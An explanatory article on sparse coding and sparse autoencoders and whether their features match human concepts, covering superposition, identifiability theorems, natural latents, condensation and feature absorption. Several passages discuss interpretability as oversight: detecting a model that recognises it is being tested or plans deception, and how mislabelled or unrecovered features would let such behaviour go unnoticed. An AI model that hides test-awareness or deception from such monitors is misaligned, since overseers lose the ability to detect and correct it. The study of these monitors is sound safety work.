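# Does enforced sparsity make machine concepts converge on human concepts?

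## What a sparse code is and what it means for concepts to match

A sparse code describes each input by switching on a few units out of many. Written English works a little like this, since a sentence uses only a dozen or two of the language's hundreds of thousands of words. Neuroscientists began using the idea decades ago to explain how brains represent the world. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now fit sparse codes to the internal activity of language models, and many of the resulting units respond to things people have words for, such as a famous bridge, Arabic script or flattery. Some of these researchers hope that sparsity pushes machines towards human concepts in general. Others think that a sparse description adds distortions, or that units people can interpret would have appeared without it.

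Whether a model's concepts match human ones matters for oversight. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presents its interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) as a way to read a model's workings in plain language and detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. An overseer would like to know, for example, whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, begins the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose an overseer finds a unit that seems to track this recognition and labels it "this is a test". The label is useful only if the unit responds to what people mean by those words. If it responds to exam-like formatting instead, it won't activate during a realistic test that lacks the formatting, and the overseer will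 conclude that the model behaved well without recognising the test, even if it did recognise it.

### The sparse coding objective

At any moment a layer of a neural network holds a list of numbers, one per neuron. That list is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons. A photograph is a vector too, with a number for each pixel. A dictionary is a set of directions in such a space, and a code specifies how far to go along each direction so that the steps add up to the input. Sparse coding looks for a dictionary $D$ and codes $z$ that keep this cost low over many inputs $x$:

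$$\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. L1, written $\|z\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. L0 is the number of nonzero coefficients.

For example, let the input be (3, 4), and let the dictionary hold three directions of length 1: $a$ = (1, 0), $b$ = (0, 1) and $c$ = (0.6, 0.8). The code $3a + 4b$ rebuilds the input exactly, with an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 7. The code $5c$ also rebuilds it exactly, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 5. At $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first code and 0.5 for the second, so using the single direction gives the smaller penalty. Training adjusts the directions as well as the codes, and it keeps a direction like $c$ only if many inputs lie along it.

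Sparsity usually means L0, but the slope of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so it gives no guidance to a training method that follows slopes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for penalising L1 instead in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. L1 has a usable slope, but it also makes every coefficient slightly smaller, which researchers call shrinkage. In the example, $4.95c$ has a total loss of 0.4975, slightly less than that of the exact answer. Training can also reduce the L1 penalty without making the code sparser, by halving a coefficient and doubling the length of its direction. Fixing the length of the directions prevents this. A hard top-k limit avoids both problems by keeping the $k$ largest coefficients and setting the rest to zero.

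### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

People need a dictionary to read a network because its neurons are often unreadable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things a person would consider unrelated.

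The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A feature is a property of inputs that a direction or unit responds to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference does little harm as long as features rarely occur together, and a threshold can filter much of it out.

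Spaces with thousands of dimensions have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes an ordering in which active features are far fewer than neurons, neurons far fewer than features, and features far fewer than the patterns they can form. Barez and colleagues stress, though, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and dictionary methods can return readable features from a network that has no superposition. Finding readable features is therefore weak evidence that the model stored them in superposition.

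A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It works as follows.

1. The language model processes some text, and the researcher records the activation vector at one place in the model.
2. An encoder multiplies the vector by learned weights, adds a bias to each result and sets negative values to zero.
3. This yields the latents, the units of the autoencoder. There are usually many more of them than neurons, and nearly all are zero for any given input.
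4. A decoder multiplies each active latent by its direction in the dictionary and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector.

Training reduces the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. The encoder has to learn weights and biases that set the activations of $a$ and $b$ to zero when $c$ alone can reconstruct the input, or rely on a top-1 limit to discard them. If it only measured how far (3, 4) extends along $a$, $b$ and $c$, it would return 3, 4 and 5, and the decoder would rebuild (6, 8), double the input.

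Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token (a word or word fragment). One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and also responded to images of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

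The training objective doesn't refer to people, words or meanings. After training, a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a latent most and proposes a name for it. Any match between latents and human concepts has to come from the data, the model or some fit between sparsity and the way people divide the world into concepts.

### Where the sparsity is enforced

Enforced sparsity means a penalty or a hard limit during training, and researchers apply it in three quite different places.

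The oldest kind of sparse code is learned directly from raw data, with no other model involved. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field fitted one to photographs of natural scenes and found filters resembling those of cells in the visual cortex.

Fitting a dictionary to a finished model with a sparse autoencoder leaves the model unchanged, so the sparsity shapes only the description of the model. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A latent that resembles a human concept could reflect a concept in the model, or it could reflect how the dictionary divides up something else.

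Training can also enforce sparsity in the model itself, and this is the only one of the three that could change which concepts a language model forms. Barez and colleagues review several attempts. One, the softmax linear unit, lets a strong response in one neuron suppress the others in its layer. This made more neurons readable, but the suppressed ones still weakly carried mixtures of features, which a later normalisation step could amplify again. Another method keeps only the largest connection weights and sets the rest to zero, leaving under 1% of them nonzero in some models. The circuits behind particular behaviours become much smaller, but the model performs worse and requires more computing, and the method has been hard to extend beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

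Bricken and colleagues trained models with the sparsest activity possible, a single active neuron at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose there are four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word, and one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for the first feature alone, the average prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The model therefore predicts better when the neuron mixes two features than when it represents only one. This argument applies to models trained to predict words, and an autoencoder trained on squared error may not have the same problem. But it does show that sparse activity alone isn't enough to guarantee readable units.

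Networks sometimes become sparse even when no term in the training objective rewards sparsity. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, found that adding noise to the inputs during training made networks' activity sparse, and that networks trained this way on small photographs developed edge detectors like those in biological vision. Noise is arguably a pressure too, so the distinction between enforced and spontaneous sparsity may be less clear than the definitions suggest.

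### Three grades of match

"The model has the same concept as people" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

Two systems have a geometric match when they treat the same inputs as similar, whatever units they use. They have an axis match when an individual unit in each responds to the same property. They have a match in use when they apply a concept to the same cases, including new and manipulated ones.

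The table gives the responses of two systems, each with two units, to four objects. The systems have the same geometry but different axes.

| Object | System A, unit 1 | System A, unit 2 | System B, unit 1 | System B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Elephant | +1 | +1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Marble | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Truck | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1.41 |

In system A, unit 1 separates animals from other things and unit 2 separates large things from small ones. Rotating system A by 45 degrees gives system B and leaves every distance between objects unchanged. In both systems, mouse and elephant are 2 apart, and mouse and truck are 2.83 apart. But unit 1 of system B is positive for elephants, negative for marbles and zero for mice and trucks, and no ordinary word describes that grouping.

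The standard tools for comparing networks would give these two a perfect score. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that most of these tools deliberately ignore rotation because they are meant to compare the information in a whole population of neurons rather than the tuning of each one. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) makes the same point about the usual comparisons between models and brains. For some layers, rotation makes no difference to the network either. Elhage and colleagues note that if you apply an invertible transformation to a model's word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, the model behaves identically but has completely different axes.

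The sparsity penalty does distinguish between rotations, which is why it might matter for axis match. In the table, however, it favours system B, the sparser code. Each object needs two active units in system A, with an L1 of 2, but only one in system B, with an L1 of 1.41. An autoencoder whose latents cannot go negative would achieve the same reduction in L1 with four latents, one per object, and would have no latent for "animal" or "large". A good part of the dispute depends on whether real data behave like this toy example, which is an empirical question.

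*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) names two rival hypotheses about how closely networks trained from different starting points match. The "convergent basis hypothesis" is that they learn similar individual units, and the "arbitrary basis hypothesis" is that they share a geometry but have arbitrarily rotated axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two sufficiently minimal networks on a sufficiently hard task match up to a linear transformation in adjacent layers, they must also match unit by unit. Deployed language models may or may not be minimal enough for this result to apply. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that overlap between sets of active latents aligns with human conceptual structure, but less strongly than cosine similarity, a geometric measure, does.

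Match in use is an even stricter standard. A unit that agreed with the "animal" unit on all four objects could still differ from it by firing for a robot dog, and comparing the two on the original objects would not reveal this. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and define the mismatch between a person's concept and a unit as the inputs that belong to one set but not the other. They measure this mismatch both on the available data and over the wider space of possible inputs. A unit can match perfectly on the data and still cover large regions that contain no data.

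Testing for this requires intervention or new cases. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, first match latents to concepts that people have marked in images. They then alter one attribute of an image and check whether the matched latents respond selectively and in the expected direction. A latent can also fire when its concept is absent or fail to fire when it is present, and researchers have measured the first error much better than the second. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about a thousand activations of each of several hand-picked latents, and found that strong activations fitted the proposed label very well. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. An overseer watching for deception needs that second measurement at least as much, because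 a detector with no false alarms can still miss most lies.

### Alien features and natural abstractions

Some features may match no concept people already have. Barez and colleagues allow for machine concepts without a natural human description, but reserve the word "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret. That definition would settle much of the question of whether features match human concepts. Elhage and colleagues avoid that restriction. They reason that if AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, relies on an important chemical structure, people may well not understand that structure at first.

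An alien feature is one that corresponds to no existing human concept. Features can be alien in different ways, and *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives examples.

- **Unfamiliar but learnable.** Researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human player, and taught them to four top grandmasters.
- **Too complex for any short description.** A paragraph or a book might convey the feature, but no phrase would. Candidates include whatever makes a model change its answer drastically when one meaningless word in a prompt changes.
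- **A familiar label with different boundaries.** In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of text reasonably well, and "sentiment neuron" became its name. Hewitt and colleagues argue that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways which the name hides.

A mislabelled feature is the most difficult kind for an overseer. When a latent is unreadable, the overseer at least knows that something is missing, but a label such as "sentiment" or "this is a test" gives them no reason to look further.

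The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a contrasting view, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate has taken place, divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system, and these small summaries are the high-level concepts people typically use. For example, the pressure and temperature of a gas can replace a description of all its molecules for most purposes. The second claim is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will use approximately the same summaries. The hypothesis does not mention sparsity, and "approximately the same" does not specify which grade of match to expect.

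There are three positions on enforced sparsity. The first is that sparsity recovers concepts that people and machines share, because the world is made of many things, only a few of which are present at once. The second is that sparsity distorts concepts, splitting or merging them to reduce the number of active units, as the four objects in the table suggest it might. The third is that readable concepts arise without enforced sparsity, from the task, the data or the architecture. This third position is consistent with natural abstraction, because if the concepts exist in the world, a learner should not need a sparsity penalty to find them.

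## The case that sparsity recovers concepts people share

The hope that sparsity leads different learners to the same concepts comes from an old problem in statistics. Suppose a psychologist gives thousands of people ten tests and tries to explain the scores by hidden factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. The usual model is $x = As$, where $s$ lists a person's factor values, $x$ lists the test scores, and the matrix $A$ describes how strongly each factor affects each test. If the factors follow independent bell curves of equal width, no amount of data can identify them. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, you can rotate the factors by any angle and rotate the columns of $A$ to match without changing the predicted distribution of scores. A model with the factors "verbal" and "spatial" therefore fits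 no better than one with "verbal plus spatial" and "verbal minus spatial".

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. A Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution is fully described by its means and covariances. Ten test scores have 55 distinct variances and covariances, but with ten factors the matrix $A$ has 100 entries. Statisticians would say this model is not identifiable, meaning that the data would not determine its parameters. A network's activity is ambiguous in the same way until something singles out one set of axes.

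### How sparse factors fix the axes

Two independent Gaussian factors of equal width produce a round cloud of points, which looks the same from every angle. Two sparse factors, each usually zero, produce something closer to a cross, with most points on one of two lines, and only one pair of axes lies along those lines.

Sparsity measures depend on the direction of the axes. A point at (1, 0) has one active coordinate. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, its coordinates become (0.71, 0.71), so L0 rises from 1 to 2 and L1 rises from 1 to 1.41, although the point is still at distance 1 from the origin. Even a 10-degree turn raises L1 to 1.16. A learner penalized for activity can therefore lower its penalty by turning the axes back until they line up with the factors. It can still list the factors in any order, flip their signs or change their units, but none of these changes mixes one factor with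 another.

The symmetry breaks because the factors are non-Gaussian, and sparse factors are only one example. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives the proofs. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the directions in which the data look least Gaussian. It works because a sum of independent quantities is generally closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the quantities themselves, so the least Gaussian directions tend to match single factors rather than mixtures.

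The distinction matters because ICA can recover factors that a sparsity penalty gets wrong. For example, two factors that are each spread evenly between −1 and 1 are almost never zero. ICA finds them, but a learner that minimises L1 picks blends of them, because the average L1 is 1 on the true axes and 0.94 after a 45-degree rotation. The mouse, elephant, marble and truck in the earlier table are a similar case, since every object there has a definite value for both "animal" and "large". So for a sparsity penalty to recover the factors behind the data, those factors have to be sparse too.

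Optimists think they usually are, because any photograph or news story contains only a tiny fraction of the things it could.

### More factors than dimensions

The simplest form of ICA assumes as many factors as measurements, but superposition means that a network has more features than neurons. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) extends the uniqueness result to that case. The extension assumes that each input combines at most $k$ of $m$ directions, and that no two codes with $k$ or fewer active entries produce the same input. Given enough varied inputs, any learner that rebuilds all of them with $m$ directions, using at most $k$ for each input, must find the original directions and codes, up to order and scale.

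The proof is short when $k$ is 1. Every input then lies along a single original direction. A second learner that also uses one direction per input must have a direction along each original. It can't use one direction for two originals, because those two would then lie along the same line. So each of its $m$ directions matches exactly one original.

This is the main reason to expect sparse learners to converge, even if they have different architectures, starting points, or views of the data. Hillar and Sommer discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers randomly compressed patches of natural photographs to half their size and then learned a sparse code for the compressed patches. The learned dictionary looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated the codes with the full patches, they recovered the same edge-like filters that sparse coding finds in uncompressed photographs.

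The guarantee requires "enough varied inputs", which can mean a very large number. One of the sample sizes that Hillar and Sommer prove sufficient is $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$, which allows for $k+1$ examples of every possible combination of $k$ active directions out of $m$. For 10 active directions out of 1,000, that is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ examples. They expect smaller samples to suffice, and in practice sparse coding works with far fewer, but the guarantee doesn't cover realistic cases.

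### From the world to a sparse code in three steps

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to neural networks in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They assume that hidden factors, such as whether an elephant is present, generate a network's input data. Their argument has three steps.

1. Training leads the network to represent those factors linearly, so that each factor adds its own direction to the activity.
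2. Sparse coding separates the directions, even when there are more of them than neurons.
3. A test of interpretability shows whether the separation has worked.

The linear step is surprising because neither images nor networks are linear. Averaging photographs of an elephant and a pink ball produces a blur. But when Klindt and colleagues added a vision network's activity vectors for two such pictures, the sum resembled the network's vector for a single picture containing both objects. Over ten examples of this kind, the resemblance clearly beat a baseline, while adding the pixels did not beat it.

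They rely on a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues for a general explanation. If a network trained to classify inputs reaches the best possible value of its training objective, and the data meet certain assumptions, then its activity is a linear function of the hidden factors behind the data. This is a strong result because, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, a general nonlinear mixture of independent factors can't be identified from separate samples alone. A learner needs extra information, such as the order of events in time, and here the class labels provide it. When people have chosen the classes, though, any match with human concepts may come partly from the labels.

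Klindt and colleagues also acknowledge that the first two steps aren't yet compatible. The theorem assumes that the factors are dense, meaning active most of the time, and that there are exactly as many of them as the network has dimensions. The sparse coding step needs factors that are sparse and more numerous than the dimensions.

That second step uses compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from few measurements. If at most $K$ of $N$ factors are active, recovery succeeds with high probability when the number of dimensions $M$ exceeds a constant times $K \log(N/K)$. With 100 active factors out of a million, $K \log(N/K)$ is about 920, and large language models have widths in the thousands. The standard theory allows any decoding method, but the next layer of a network may have to read features linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features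 Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, show that linear reading reduces the capacity. At reasonable levels of sparsity, a layer can still hold exponentially more features than it has neurons.

Compressed sensing also assumes a known dictionary, but a researcher studying a network has to learn it. Finding the best sparse code is computationally hard in general, so sparse autoencoders approximate it in a single pass. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of encoder can't achieve the best possible recovery. They suggest that this may be why autoencoders don't always find the same features in different models, even though the theory predicts a unique answer. If so, an unstable dictionary is weak evidence against the theory, but the predicted answer is of little use to researchers whose tools don't find it.

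The third step has to be indirect because nobody can inspect the true factors. Klindt and colleagues propose measuring how well people understand the recovered units. In the word intrusion task, for example, people see several words that strongly activate a unit mixed with one that doesn't, such as "one, two, three, elephant", and try to spot the outsider. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study that compared a sparse code for words with a standard dense one. The two codes predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but precision on an interpretability task was 92% for the sparse code and 46% for the dense one. The codes seem to have contained much the same information about words, with the sparse one arranging it along axes that people could interpret.

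This is good evidence that sparse codes can be easier to interpret. It can't show that the hidden factors of the world are human concepts, because Klindt and colleagues build that assumption into their test. They assume that the true factors are more interpretable than mixtures of them, just as a unit for elephants is easier to understand than one for elephants and balls. A true factor that meant nothing to people would therefore fail the test, and a mixture that suited human habits could pass it. They also note that human judgements of similarity depend on context. In "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is "android" if the list is about fruit and "orange" if it is about operating systems.

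### Atomic features

The most developed version of the argument concerns language models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a single postulate. They suppose that a model's representation of any text $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = Az(x)$$

where the $M$ columns of $A$ are directions, and $z(x)$ specifies how active each one is. At most $K$ activations are above zero for any text, and none is negative. The directions must also be far enough from cancelling one another that different sparse codes produce clearly different representations. Peng and colleagues call the directions and their activations atoms.

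A further assumption, the richness condition, is that for every set of $K$ atoms, the possible texts include ones that combine those atoms in many different proportions. If "tree" and "sidewalk" could only appear together at equal strength, a single direction for the pair could replace the two separate ones. If their strengths vary freely, no finite list of fixed blends can cover every case.

Theorem 1 compares the atomic dictionary with every other dictionary that describes the representations exactly and has equally distinct sparse codes.

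- No rival can have a shorter description length, meaning a lower limit on the number of active directions.
- A rival with the same size and the same description length is the atomic dictionary with its entries in a different order.
- A rival with fewer directions must use at least $2K$ of them on some input.

Suppose there are 100,000 atoms and at most 64 are active at once. A dictionary with 99,999 directions would have to allow at least 128 active directions to stay exact.

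Peng and colleagues explain the trade-off with an invented word. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might save effort by calling the scene "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they could introduce "nosidewalk" and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". They would then have two words in their vocabulary, as they would with "tree" and "sidewalk", but they would need both to describe one tree. The invented vocabulary saves effort only as long as the scene never changes.

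The richness condition requires every combination of 64 atoms out of 100,000 to be possible, and there are more than $10^{230}$ such combinations. A text can mention almost any combination of things, but some properties exclude each other. For example, no text is both under ten words long and over a thousand words long, so the condition would fail as stated if both properties were atoms.

Real sparse autoencoders don't meet the terms of Theorem 1 anyway. They are probably much smaller than the full set of atoms, they only approximate the model's activity, and they learn from one particular collection of text. Theorem 2, the recovery principle, covers this situation. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over every atom rarer than the $m$ most common ones. A dictionary of size $m$ whose error is within a constant factor of the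 best possible will approximately recover atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C \, T(m)$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the threshold. A small dictionary should therefore contain many of the same common features as a large one, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, and the results supported them.

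The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on how quickly atom frequencies fall off. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows at least as fast as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. A dictionary 100 times larger guarantees about 10 times as many atoms if $\alpha$ = 2, but only about 1.5 times as many if $\alpha$ = 1.1. Word frequencies have an exponent close to 1, so if atoms resemble words in this respect, the guarantee is very weak. Peng and colleagues themselves call the bound fairly weak, and their simulated autoencoders recovered many more atoms than it guarantees.

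The recovery principle also requires every atom to appear without every other atom reasonably often. Ordinary concepts break this rule all the time, because every text about dogs is also a text about pets. Theorem 3 extends the result to families with one parent and two children, such as "pet", "dog" and "cat", where the parent is active whenever a child is. The directions are no longer unique, because for any $\lambda \geq 0$

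$$z_{pet}\,a_{pet} + z_{dog}\,a_{dog} = (z_{pet} + \lambda z_{dog})\,a_{pet} + z_{dog}\,(a_{dog} - \lambda a_{pet})$$

The right-hand side removes some of the "pet" direction from "dog" and activates "pet" more strongly to compensate. But each unit is still active on exactly the same texts, and the theorem recovers those sets of texts. Parents and children should therefore both appear in a large enough dictionary. In a smaller one, the children may absorb the parent, which critics regard as one of sparsity's main distortions.

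Peng and colleagues checked their proofs by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, so whether the argument holds depends on its premises. They suggest, only as a hypothesis, that there may be pressure towards shared concepts if humans and AI systems both rely on sparse representations.

### Natural latents and condensation

Two other theories of shared concepts have come out of research on AI alignment, and neither starts from sparse activity.

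John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis now has a more exact form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different hidden variables to explain them. Each agent's variable accounts for everything that connects the two parts, so that once you know its value, one part tells you nothing more about the other. This is the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob has chosen. The answer is that she can be sure exactly when she could also work out its value from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. (A latent in this sense is a hidden variable in a model of the world, and not a unit of an autoencoder.)

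The proof, stated informally, begins with Bob's variable, which must capture everything the two parts have in common. Alice can read her variable off either part, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob can use one of the parts itself as his variable. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, she must be able to read it off that part.

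The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. You can measure it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, measuring the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no further information about those in a distant chunk. Some systems have no natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion essay, gives the example of three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias explains what the flips have in common, but you can't work it out from one flip. If you divide 1,000 flips into two halves, each half gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is an approximate natural latent.

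The natural latents argument doesn't require sparsity. A gas always has a temperature, so a unit that tracked it would almost always be active. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to use natural latents because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts. But a system can store little information while keeping many units active. Their guarantee is also weaker than a match between individual units, since it ensures only that Alice's variable is some function of Bob's. That function may be complicated, and Bob may spread the information over thousands of units.

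The mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation divides the world into many variables instead of one. Demski (2025), in the review *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, putting the equations in their own notebook, tagged for both subjects, reduces the total because a clerk asked about both fetches the equations only once.

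Answering a set of questions requires reading at least as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions. Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that if two agents each have a perfect arrangement for the same questions, then any notebook in one, taken together with all the more general notebooks above it, contains the same information as the corresponding notebooks in the other. They also show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) claims roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will find it.

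Condensation involves something like sparsity. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, calls it local relevance, meaning that a typical question needs only a small part of the stored information. Local relevance is a property of the links between notebooks and questions, and it doesn't restrict how often a variable is active. The theory also allows variables that matter to every question, such as a coin's bias when the questions are about its flips. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses a related idea to deal with rotation. If each factor affects only some of the measurements in a suitable pattern, then $A$ contains many zeros, and rotating the factors fills some of them in. Sparse links of this kind can fix the axes even when the factors are Gaussian and always active. A standard sparse autoencoder penalises activity, so it doesn't enforce this kind of sparsity.

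It isn't yet clear how much of the world condenses well. Demski notes that some sets of questions have no perfect or even nearly perfect arrangement, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, says the worked examples are still rather artificial. He also suspects that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points of a visual scene, don't fit the strongest version of the theory.

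### From shared factors to human concepts

The sparse coding theorems support the claim that two learners should end up with matching units if the same sparse factors underlie what they both see and both code those factors efficiently. Applying this to people also requires assuming that human concepts are those factors.

The best defence of that assumption is how easily people learn words. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* considers all $2^{2^{8000000}}$ ways to sort one-megabyte images into those that show a dog and those that don't. Picking one out from labelled examples alone would take about $2^{8000000}$ examples, yet people usually understand what someone means by "dog" after one to five. They must have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word, and the speaker's list must be much the same, even though the two have never seen the same dogs. This suggests that ordinary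 concepts reflect patterns that different learners can find independently, and that a machine studying the same world might find them too.

The case is stronger for language models because people wrote much of the text these models learn from, and they wrote it to convey a few things at a time. Peng and colleagues give the example of a headline announcing that Djokovic had overwhelmed Nadal for the Wimbledon title. It conveys the sport, the two players, a final and a decisive win, and little else. The factors behind the headline are largely the concepts its writer had in mind, so a sparse code that recovers those factors would recover human concepts.

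But text also has factors that no writer chose, such as a website's template or the way software breaks words into tokens. If these are common and vary independently, sparsity favors including them just as much. The word-learning argument has a similar gap. People share bodies, senses and many purposes as well as a world, and any of these could explain why their lists of candidates agree. A model trained on text shares few of them, and which distinctions are worth drawing may depend on a learner's goals.

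Peng and colleagues point to Swadesh lists, which linguists compiled from concepts that nearly all languages have words for, such as "I", "river", "knee" and "to drink". They suggest that the recovery principle could help explain this overlap, since different societies would keep the most useful atoms. The lists do show remarkable agreement, but only on the most basic vocabulary, and even there the boundaries vary. For example, "green" is on the list, but Vietnamese has one everyday word, *xanh*, for both green and blue. We also can't tell from agreement between human languages whether the cause is sparse coding or human biology.

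The assumption that factors are sparse also fits some human concepts better than others. Elephants and tennis finals are absent from most scenes and texts, but every object has a size, an age and a temperature, and every sentence has some degree of formality. People have concepts for these properties too, and the sparse coding theorems give no reason to expect a sparse code to recover them as single units.

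The recovery guarantees are weakest for the concepts an overseer would most need to find, such as a model recognising a test or planning a deception. These are probably rare in the training data, and the recovery principle favours common features. It also requires that features sometimes occur separately. If every test in the data came with exam-like formatting, the features for the test and the formatting would always be active together, and the overseer could not tell from any sparse code which of them a unit had detected.

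## The case that sparsity distorts concepts

Every Labrador is a dog, so adding "dog" to a description that already includes "Labrador" gives no new information. People still have the concept "dog" and apply it to Labradors. In a sparse code, though, every active unit increases the sparsity penalty, so leaving out the "dog" unit lowers it. Critics of enforced sparsity think this problem is general, because the penalty favours short descriptions and the shortest description is often not the one people use.

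### Absorption

Suppose a model represents "dog" as a direction $p$ and "Labrador" as a direction $c$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Its activity is $p + c$ for a Labrador and $p$ for any other dog.

A person would probably choose a dictionary with one latent for $p$ ("dog") and one for $c$ ("Labrador"). A Labrador then activates both at strength 1, for an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2. If the second latent instead points halfway between $p$ and $c$, it can rebuild $p + c$ by itself at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so L0 falls to 1 and L1 to 1.41. For other dogs, L0 and L1 are both 1 in either dictionary, and both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly. But in the sparser dictionary, the "dog" latent is active for every dog except Labradors.

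*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect, in which a child latent absorbs its parent's direction. Absorption depends on the child never occurring without the parent. If $c$ could occur alone, the second dictionary would have to subtract $p$ to rebuild it, and latents can't be negative. Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial features. A sparse autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the blend when one occurred only alongside another. At the frequencies they used (25% of inputs for the parent and 5% for the child), absorption cuts the average L1 penalty for the pair from 0.30 to 0.27.

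They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using spelling as a test because the right answers are known. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but on "short" a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to spell the word. Switching it off had little effect once the team had removed its "starts with S" component.

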